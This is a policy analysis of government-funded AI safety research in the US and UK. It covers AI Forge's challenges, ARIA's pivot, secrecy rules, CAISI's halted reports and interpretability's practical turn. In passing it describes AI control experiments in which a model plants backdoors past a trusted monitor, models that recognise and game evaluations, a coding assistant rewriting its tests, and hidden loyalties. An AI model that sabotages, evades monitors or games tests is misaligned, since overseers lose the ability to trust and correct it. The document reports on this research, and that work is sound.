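| Trace slow-building failures without looking inside the model | Record where every component came from | Resist attackers who adapt |
| Automate explanations for different users | Confine AI agents in secure "sandboxes" | Protect groups of agents when an attacker controls some |
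| Explain an agent's plans, tools and memory | Correct an agent while it is running | Secure systems that keep learning |
| Judge the work of AI scientists | Design tests that predict real performance | Create credible robustness benchmarks |

A university may submit only one short proposal per round, on one challenge. If five of its research groups have good ideas, it must drop four before applying, and administrators may prefer the one that follows the official wording most closely. DARPA revises the challenges every six months and expects to invite proposals about as often. This helps it keep up with a fast-moving field, but the challenges could change twice during a 12-month project.

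### Two meanings of control

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". AISI would call that alignment.

| Term | AISI and most alignment researchers | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions | No separate heading |
| Control | Preventing dangerous actions even if a system attempts them | Building systems that reliably do what people intend |
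| Interpretability | Studying what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does | Making a system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people |

The difference affects how researchers test a system. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent reliable, doing what its operator wants in 999 of 1,000 tasks, and only ten of the tasks give it a chance to do serious damage. If its one failure is random, there is a 1 per cent chance that it falls on a dangerous task, so the agent is reasonably safe. If the agent is waiting for an opportunity to do damage, the failure will be on one of those ten tasks, so the agent is not safe even though it is just as reliable.

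Control researchers therefore plan for a system that is trying to get around their safeguards. In 2023 Redwood Research had a strong model write code while a weaker but trusted model and a limited number of human reviewers checked it for sabotage. Redwood told the strong model to plant backdoors, then measured how many got through and how much useful work the arrangement still produced. A test of ordinary reliability would have measured only how well the model wrote code when it was trying to help.

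DARPA has considered this problem. In its sandboxing challenge, it assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy because its goals have diverged from the operator's. In its evaluation challenge, it warns that agents can learn to recognise a test, and asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. The first control challenge covers two standard alignment problems. One is goal misspecification, in which the training reward fails to capture what people want, as with the coding assistant that rewrites its tests. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves well in training but goes wrong in a new situation.

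An alignment researcher and a control researcher could therefore both apply under "control" without relabelling their work. But any future figure for AI Forge's spending on control will also include work on tracking software components, which is mostly ordinary software security.

DARPA's idea of interpretability is also broad. It wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that suit a particular user and help them foresee failures and decide when to step in. Researchers are supposed to test these explanations on tasks like the user's real ones. This continues the approach of DARPA's Explainable AI programme, but the first challenge also covers which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, topics that the earlier programme mostly missed. DARPA also warns that automatic explanations may be fluent but false.

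Two of the five interpretability challenges are not about interpretability in the usual sense. In one, researchers must explain failures without looking inside the model. In the other, they must find ways to judge AI-generated science when the AI knows more than the judges. The second challenge mentions scalable oversight, so an American academic who works on debate could apply to AI Forge as an interpretability researcher.

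Research without an obvious user will fit less well. A study of how a model represents grammar might reveal something important about neural networks in general. But the researchers would have to connect it to a national security challenge and show a result within a year, which a team building a diagnostic tool could do fairly easily.

### A question that DARPA has already answered

Most AI models stop learning once their developer finishes training them. With continual learning, a model keeps adjusting to new data while people use it. DARPA considers this essential in combat because periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. In its robustness challenge on the subject, DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure.

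Whether the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks is itself a research question. Suppose a system that identifies vehicles passes its safety tests on Monday and learns from 10,000 new images on Tuesday. The tests were run on an earlier version of the system, and an enemy may have supplied some of the new images. An army could instead retrain the system once a week and test each new version, but the system would always be slightly out of date. The better choice depends on how fast the enemy changes tactics, how often continual learning goes wrong and how much harm a corrupted system could do. The answer may be quite different for a spam filter than for a system that helps select targets.

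Continual learning also makes DARPA's provenance challenge harder. DARPA wants records that an operator can use to see exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. A system that never stops learning has a new version after every update, and nobody can review them all.

DARPA at least states its assumption openly, and researchers can still find evidence against it. A team that showed that every known defence fails would help answer the question DARPA skipped. But a proposal to study when armed forces should avoid continual learning would fit the challenge badly, so such evidence would probably come from a project that had failed at its official task.

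### Why ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI began with a more ambitious goal than the other two programmes. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

Imagine an AI system that manages an electricity grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. With an invented limit, it might be:

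P(blackout if the AI system acts) − P(blackout if it does nothing) ≤ 0.001

The AI system has to supply a proof that its plan meets this condition. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper blocks any plan without a valid one. As in control research, nobody has to trust the AI system. But the proof applies to the engineers' model of the grid, so it gives little assurance about dangers they left out. Part of the research is therefore on monitors that compare the model's predictions with what actually happens.

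ARIA had planned to hold a competition to choose and fund a dedicated team to train AI systems for this work. It cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the £18 million it had set aside for the team into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

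Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. DARPA had shown in the previous decade that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even aboard a helicopter, but the proofs took enormous human labour, much of which ARIA expects AI to do.

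Dalrymple cancelled the competition because AI companies were about to supply what it would have funded, even without ARIA's money. That was a sound reason, but applicants lost the work they had put into their proposals, which some had presumably almost finished.

The programme moved further from alignment when it turned to cybersecurity. A verified firewall can protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack without making any AI system less likely to attempt one. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help ARIA still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. ARIA now relies on other people's alignment research more than it pays for its own, although *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of AI safety among ARIA's many awards in logic and probability.

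The tools could still help with alignment indirectly. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them in training, where a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof must cover every possible case. That training would also make models better at formal reasoning, so a programme that began as an attempt to contain powerful AI could end up making AI more capable.

### New names and new remits

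In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Alignment Project opened five months later, so AISI was still interested in alignment. The change may have affected how AISI justified the work, since the project's two challenges concern actions that threaten "our collective security".

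The American change was sharper. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made the centre the AI industry's main contact in government. It was to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and test for demonstrable risks, and his examples of these were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention loss of control over AI, but this mission statement was a poor guide to what research the centre would support. The following month, the AI Action Plan made CAISI a partner in the programme that became AI Forge, which covers loss of control.

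*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that CAISI became CAISSI as the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The standards agency NIST adopted the new wording on its general AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), in September 2026. Alignment researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Anyone who now searches American government documents for the term will find what looks like a sudden rise in interest, but much of it is the government relabelling its AI work.

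### Do the programmes fund what companies neglect?

Like NSF, DARPA argues that companies underfund AI Forge's problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The general claim has some support, since Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5 per cent of staff in each of the five large AI companies it compared. Philanthropists weren't filling the gap at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million, though some of that came from companies and philanthropists.

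The argument is strongest for basic theory. Van Roy's mathematical model of misalignment is unlikely to improve next year's products, and every company can use it once he publishes it, so no company gains much by funding such work on its own. Research on the internal causes of a model's behaviour is similar, although several companies fund it.

This argument is less convincing for secure sandboxes and defences against manipulation. Companies that sell AI agents already need both, because customers won't want an agent that leaks their data. Military users have some special requirements, such as separating information by classification level, but much of the underlying engineering would be the same.

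Eight AI companies also helped choose AI Forge's challenges, and DARPA advertises the programme to them as a way to gain credibility in national security. They still might not have paid for the research themselves, because each could benefit from a good robustness benchmark while hoping that somebody else would build it. The companies may have kept some uncomfortable subjects off the list, but the challenge on predictive evaluation could well show that their products aren't ready for military use.

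UK AISI tried to test for neglect directly in its separate Challenge Fund by asking for research that would not happen without the fund's money (*Grants*). But applicants have an incentive to say that their research meets this condition. A research area can also stop being neglected quickly, as ARIA found with its plan to train specialised AI systems.

### The missing problems

The programmes give little or no attention to misuse of AI by governments, hidden loyalties in models, concentration of power, or the welfare of AI systems. AI Forge had made no awards by late August, so its challenges are the best evidence of its priorities. UK AISI, Stanford, the ELLIS Institute and the Canadian research institute Amii (2026) have described eight of the Alignment Project's 60 awards, and none of the eight is mainly about these subjects. That is a small sample, but UK AISI also limits the fund to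 risks from misaligned AI systems, which rules out some of these subjects.

Misuse by governments is the clearest omission. An AI system that helps an agency read journalists' messages illegally may be doing what its operator intends. AI Forge's definition counts such a system as under control, and a system that refused the order as needing correction. DARPA might reasonably hesitate to fund systems that overrule officials on their own judgement, and alignment researchers worry about such systems too. But it could fund research on building legal limits into a system, or on keeping records that a court could inspect. DARPA does want reliable records, though mainly so that operators can assign responsibility. It also says that national security systems must protect people's privacy, yet none of the 15 challenges is about privacy. UK AISI has a research area for criminal misuse but none for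 misuse by a state, although its work on how AI manipulates people could apply to governments too.

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to serve a particular person or organisation. For example, it might give honest legal advice except when that advice would hurt the company that made it. This is a kind of backdoor, so methods from IARPA's TrojAI programme may help to find it. AI Forge has a challenge on backdoors, but DARPA describes the threat as malicious files slipped into data from the internet. Applicants define the attacker, so a proposal about a dishonest developer might qualify. That proposal would need different safeguards, because a developer who plants a loyalty also keeps the training records that could reveal it. The subject also fits the Alignment Project, since a model with a hidden loyalty is misaligned with its users. The ELLIS team's work could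 help catch such a model if it behaves well only during tests. Hidden loyalties would probably be the easiest of the missing problems to add to AI Forge or the Alignment Project.

Concentration of power is a broader danger. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If obedient AI systems replaced enough of them, a small group could seize or keep power much more easily. Successful alignment research might increase this danger by making AI systems obey whoever controls them.

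ARIA comes closest to studying this problem. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for social and legal research on how representative institutions could govern the programme's technology. Ammann also asks whether institutions can adopt it without losing the means for people to hold them accountable. These questions belong to one of the four parts of ARIA's work on tools, while its applications begin with cybersecurity. The Yale and MIT economists' work in the Alignment Project on rules for deployed AI systems may also be relevant. AISI made 20 earlier grants for research on AI's wider effects, but its *Strengthening AI resilience* describes their purpose as protecting infrastructure and services such as hospitals, transport and financial markets.

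None of the programmes includes research on AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. This omission is the weakest evidence that governments are distorting the field, because most definitions of alignment research don't include welfare and it isn't obviously the responsibility of a security institute or a defence agency.

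Industry funding has similar gaps. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in awards to 11 recipients from a fund that the forum, an AI industry body, helped set up. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content such as faked video. None was about the four missing problems, so government sponsorship can't be the whole explanation. Companies have a reason to avoid research on loyalties that their executives might order, and governments have a reason to avoid research on their own misuse of AI. Philanthropists are freer of both conflicts, though less so when their money comes from AI companies.

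## Who may take part in government-backed AI safety work, and what may be published?

A government that funds AI safety research can decide who works on it and has some power over what they publish. In 2026 the US government used these powers in nearly opposite ways. AI Forge asks university teams to release their work openly but limits who may lead them, while the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

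### What the law can keep secret

The main protection for open research at American universities is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 after several years of argument about how much the Soviet Union was learning from American laboratories. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to keep federally funded results secret, it should classify them. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

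DARPA quotes the directive's definition of fundamental research in its general terms for grants. The definition covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and excludes work whose results people ordinarily restrict for commercial or national security reasons. The definition is a little circular, because it protects whatever researchers already tend to publish. If secrecy became normal in some part of AI research, that part would have a weaker claim to protection.

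DARPA's terms also let the government alone decide which projects count as fundamental research. Suppose a university wants to study how models recognise that they are being tested. If DARPA accepts the project as fundamental research, it doesn't expect to limit publication. Otherwise, the university has to change the project or accept restrictions. A later president could also withdraw NSDD-189 without Congress's approval, because it is a directive rather than a law.

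President Obama's 2009 order on classification applies to information that the government owns, controls or produces, including work that contractors do for it. Officials may classify this information only if they find that disclosure could damage national security, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A paper by an independent researcher normally can't be classified, though work on nuclear weapons is the main exception. When CAISI tests a company's model, the government produces the results and may be able to classify them, even though the company owns the model. The company can still publish its own tests unless it has agreed not to.

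Secrecy orders on inventions, like the two that cryptographers received in 1978, can apply to private work, but only if someone has applied for a patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. Few alignment researchers apply for patents, but a company that tried to patent a way of monitoring AI agents would be more likely to receive an order.

Export controls also apply regardless of who funded the work. As in the 1970s, they cover sharing listed technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Published information and most fundamental research are still exempt, but a university that accepts a clause restricting publication can lose the exemption, and may then need a licence before a foreign student can join the project.

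In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most capable AI models. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Governments can control materials instead of information, as the select agent rules do for microbes. A rule on weights is closer to controlling materials than to limiting what papers may be published.

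| Tool | What triggers it | Can it reach work the state did not fund? |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Federal funding of fundamental research | No, and its protection doesn't extend there either |
| Classification | An official finds that releasing government information could harm national security | Rarely |
| Invention secrecy order | A patent application that a defence agency considers dangerous | Yes |
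| Export controls | Sending listed technology abroad or sharing it with a foreigner | Yes, but published research is usually exempt |

### What secrecy cost inventors in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Duke University economist Daniel Gross studied the largest American effort to keep inventions secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders worked much like those cryptographers later received, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

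Gross compared these inventions with others from the same period and similar technical fields that stayed public. He looked at how often later patents built on each group and what companies invented after receiving an order.

Secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder for companies to turn inventions into products. Companies also moved their patenting away from fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and this lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. But Gross found that the programme did keep sensitive technology out of public view.

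The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which inventions to hide. An improved bomb fuse may have led to few civilian follow-on inventions even if it had been published, and Gross would then wrongly attribute their scarcity to secrecy. Comparing inventions within the same field removes only part of this problem. The benefit of secrecy is even harder to measure. Gross could show that the public didn't learn about an invention, but not whether Germany or Japan would have used it.

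Gross's finding about companies is the most useful one for alignment research. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers left no good record of which topics authors had avoided, but Gross could observe companies avoiding whole fields, even long after the restriction had ended. A company has to make money from its inventions, though, so it had more reason to avoid a field than a professor would.

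### The terms of AI Forge's first cycle

AI Forge treats all its university projects as fundamental research. This suits academics, who need publications for their careers, and students, who need them to graduate. It is less suitable for studying how a model behaves on real intelligence reports, because a team can't publish freely about classified data. The 13 government sponsors will have to try the methods on their own classified systems afterwards, possibly without the people who invented them.

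Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source licence. The programme encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and accepts equivalents such as MIT or BSD with the government's approval. AI companies gain a lot from this, since they can build the results into closed products without sharing their improvements. Other researchers gain too, as they did from the tools DARPA's GARD programme produced. A team that builds an effective attack on AI agents may be less comfortable releasing it under such a licence.

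The rules on people are much stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may serve as lead or co-lead researchers. According to GovSignals, someone on an H-1B work visa may still be a project's technical lead, so a foreign scientist could direct much of the work without being named lead or co-lead researcher. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a separate form justifying their involvement and upload two identity documents. A university can name them in its proposal before the government approves them, but they need approval to take part in the next stage, when teams present their plans.

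For years, people on temporary visas have earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so these rules affect a large part of the young workforce. They favour established professors, who are more likely to have citizenship or a green card. The security argument for the rules is weaker than it would be for secret work, because the teams are supposed to publish their results. Officials might still worry about what a participant learns before publication, or that someone will sabotage software that the armed forces later use. A university could argue that a citizenship rule goes against NSDD-189, but the directive gives it no right to sue.

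DARPA's general grant terms add a security review for financial and professional ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A university that learns of a problem during a project must report it within five business days, and the government may end the award. AI Forge pays universities through subcontracts with Riverside Research, a nonprofit contractor, so its final conditions may differ.

Some of the people best qualified for the work can't lead a project because of their employer. Only universities and military academies may apply. National laboratories and federally funded research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, can't take part at all. A nonprofit such as Redwood Research could probably join only as a university's partner, and Riverside Research would have to approve it.

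The limit of one proposal per university favours places with one good group over those with several, and should spread the money more widely than an open competition would. If a university sends more than one, the reviewers read only the first that meets the requirements, so a fast team could shut out a better one. Researchers can partly get around the limit by co-leading any number of proposals from other universities, but this favours people who are already well known.

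A project lasts 12 months, and its lead must spend at least a fifth of their time on it. A group that already has staff and working software can start at once, but one that needs to recruit a postdoctoral researcher may lose several months. A doctoral student will need other funding for most of their degree.

The first cycle capped each award at $1.5 million, including salaries and university overheads. At an illustrative overhead rate of 50 per cent, that leaves $1 million for the research. The cap is half the top of the range Granted AI reported, so AI Forge would need at least 24 awards, rather than a dozen, to match the Alignment Project's total. The cap is still about two and a half times the Alignment Project's average award. The programme covers computing separately, through cloud services or model credits with no fixed limit per project, which helps universities that don't own large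 computers. Teams that need to study a model's internal activity will depend on which models the programme provides.

### The halt at CAISI

CAISI was losing its independence before anyone restricted its reports. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

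In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

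CAISI has continued to publish some work, although the Associated Press and others have described it as having stopped altogether. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparing its overall abilities with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old (CAISI, 2026). NIST, the centre's parent agency, also lists a later report on GLM-5.3 and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. In November the centre released a draft on how to measure "uplift", roughly how much a model helps someone do a task, and asked for comments by February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

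The clearest sign of what changed is a joint British and American report that compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, with American models that the text doesn't name. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

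CAISI's public evaluations had already concentrated on Chinese models before June, so it is hard to say how many reports the halt suppressed. At least one change had little to do with information that could help an attacker. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study these subjects and publish the results as appropriate.

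In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on these two anonymous people, and an informal arrangement leaves few documents that could confirm it. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money, and both outcomes are possible.

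### The framework that only participants can read

The executive order behind the halt, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also created a new system for reviewing models. Agencies must develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose with the government. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outside researchers have no right to see them.

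Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order classified the benchmark but contained no provision about keeping the framework secret.

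Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text in September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them as the seven-page framework, a draft order that discusses the legal authority for the scheme, and 28 records that identify trusted partners. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. No court ruling on these claims had appeared by early November.

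### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

There are strong reasons to keep a benchmark secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and one who knew the threshold could stop just short of it. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network might also help a criminal do the same. The list of trusted partners is sensitive too, because thieves could use it to find organisations that have a copy of a model, or a login to it, before anyone else can use it.

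These reasons apply much less to the rules of the scheme. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Officials also defended the secrecy by saying the document was still changing. This is a weak reason, because agencies routinely publish drafts, as the centre did with its November guidance.

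Secret rules also favour the companies that have read them. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know which models the review covers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or the partners.

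Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, goes further and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text doesn't support this, since it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. But a company might find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Earlier in 2026, the administration named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. Outsiders would need to see the framework to judge how voluntary it is.

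Members of both parties argued that CAISI should resume its reports. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Budd also supported the NSA's role in testing, so he wanted the two agencies to divide the work rather than make everything public.

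For alignment researchers, the loss so far is mostly indirect. The secret benchmark measures hacking ability, and the order doesn't limit papers on interpretability or control. But control researchers need to know what a model could do if it tried to cause harm, because a safeguard that works on a model with weak hacking skills may fail on one with strong skills. If the best measurements are secret, these researchers have to guess what a model can do or rely on the developer.

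### What AISI and the companies publish

AISI has published more about individual models. In May 2024 it released its first test results, giving the models colour names and not revealing which company had made which. That November it and its American counterpart jointly published the results of their pre-release test of a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, but it keeps some details of the tests confidential, partly so that nobody can prepare a model for them.

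AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access, so a company that disliked a report could make the next test harder. CAISI has the same weakness. But in 2026 the White House had ordered CAISI to pause, while AISI could still publish under its own name. The Kimi K3 report shows that the two could keep working together, at least on a Chinese model.

AI companies withhold much more than either institute, mainly about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The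 average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies.

Companies are more open about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually publish a long document with each major model that describes its dangerous abilities and some of its failures. Anthropic also published its work on models that hide their aims during training, although the findings were unflattering. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks, but let them remove trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety or national security.

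These documents weaken the security argument for CAISI's silence. If a company has already announced that its model can find and exploit software flaws, a short government report confirming this gives attackers little new information. The public would still learn a good deal from it, because the company chose its own tests and has a product to sell. While CAISI's findings on American models stay private, the public has to rely on the companies that made them for much of what it knows about them.

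## Would these effects help or distort interpretability and control research?

Interpretability researchers need time and access to the internals of good models, while control researchers need realistic systems to protect and people who will try hard to defeat the safeguards. The same government contract could suit one group and hinder the other. Whether the funding helps or distorts research also depends on whether the funded work is compared with what the same money would support without conditions, with the most valuable research, or with what the next likely funder would have paid for.

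### How much could a government add to interpretability?

Interpretability is a small field, so one programme could change it noticeably. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full time on practical interpretability in 2025. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of the same survey, estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to work out exactly how networks compute their answers. If AI Forge made 24 awards at its first cycle's cap and gave a third of them to interpretability, the field would receive eight awards. If each award left $1 million after overheads and each researcher cost $200,000, the programme would pay for 40 people, or 15 to 31 per cent of the combined 2025 total of 130 to 260.

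Some of those 40 people would have found other funding. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for a podcast, described a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, mostly before governments took much interest. Government funding therefore adds fewer than 40 people, though the gain is still substantial for universities, which struggle to match company salaries.

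Access to computing may matter more. Anyone can download the largest open models, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a researcher needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to experiment on it. AI Forge offers computing on top of its grants, and NSF is setting up regional hubs that will give researchers and students in all kinds of AI-assisted science more access to computing.

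### Would a twelve-month contract have paid for the practical turn?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, looks for a "proxy task" (a test on today's models that would show real progress on the problem), and tries the simplest methods first. When it explores without a fixed goal, it aims to learn within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and drops it if it doesn't.

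One reason for the change was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries that TrojAI's evaluators also tried. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them. Researchers kept reducing a dictionary's error in reproducing a model's activity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the dictionary to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected detectors built from the dictionaries to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

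The team's main example of practical work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's group needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

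That project fits AI Forge's challenge on tests that predict real performance, and a one-year contract could easily have covered it. But an outside team would have needed access to the internal activity of an unreleased model, which a research grant doesn't provide.

A contract would have made the change of direction much harder. A university team given a year's funding in January 2024 to make sparse autoencoders more accurate would probably have met its milestones, because the error did fall that year. It would then have had little reason to ask in March whether those milestones mattered. Google DeepMind's two-week limit makes researchers hurry, but it also lets them stop, which is harder for a team that has promised twelve months of deliverables.

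No government paid Google DeepMind to become more practical. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output may miss more. Lindsey's team also has to investigate real incidents. One happened during a test by UK AISI, so a government did influence the team's priorities a little, by finding a failure rather than offering a grant.

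AI Forge's twelve-month projects are therefore not unusually short for the companies that would otherwise hire many of these researchers. If the programme's papers are very practical, it will be hard to blame DARPA, because the field was already becoming more practical.

### What the practical turn could leave out

Some researchers object to how the field chooses and judges its work, whether or not governments fund it. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning for impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and that undirected curiosity also helped produce today's AI systems and their risks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure of performance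 improves.

Nanda and colleagues want ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but they say that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it could be bad advice if every funder followed it. If Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AI Forge all do, few funders will be left to pay for ambitious work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is still developing a way to calculate how often a model will fail catastrophically from the structure that training has created inside it. Testing can't easily measure this rate. If a model fails once in ten million uses, a million tests will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how much ARC's plan changed over about 15 months, as progress on technical problems clarified the larger aim. A one-year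 contract signed at the start of that period would have ended before Winer wrote that account, and ARC could hardly have named the deliverables in the contract's early months.

### Would it have paid for the return to neurons?

Neurons are the basic units in a network's layers, so an obvious way to study a network is to find out what each one does. Many researchers gave up on this approach after 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, in the same work that traced a car detector to windows and wheels. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Two studies in 2023 seemed to confirm that the problem was severe. In a small Anthropic model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. An OpenAI project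 that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. The circuit that introduced superposition was the only example of its kind that Cammarata ever saw, and no later part of the network used the supposedly hidden information. The old image model at the centre of the dispute also had design faults that made its last layers messy. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements but the same size and data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activity were counted separately, though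 Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

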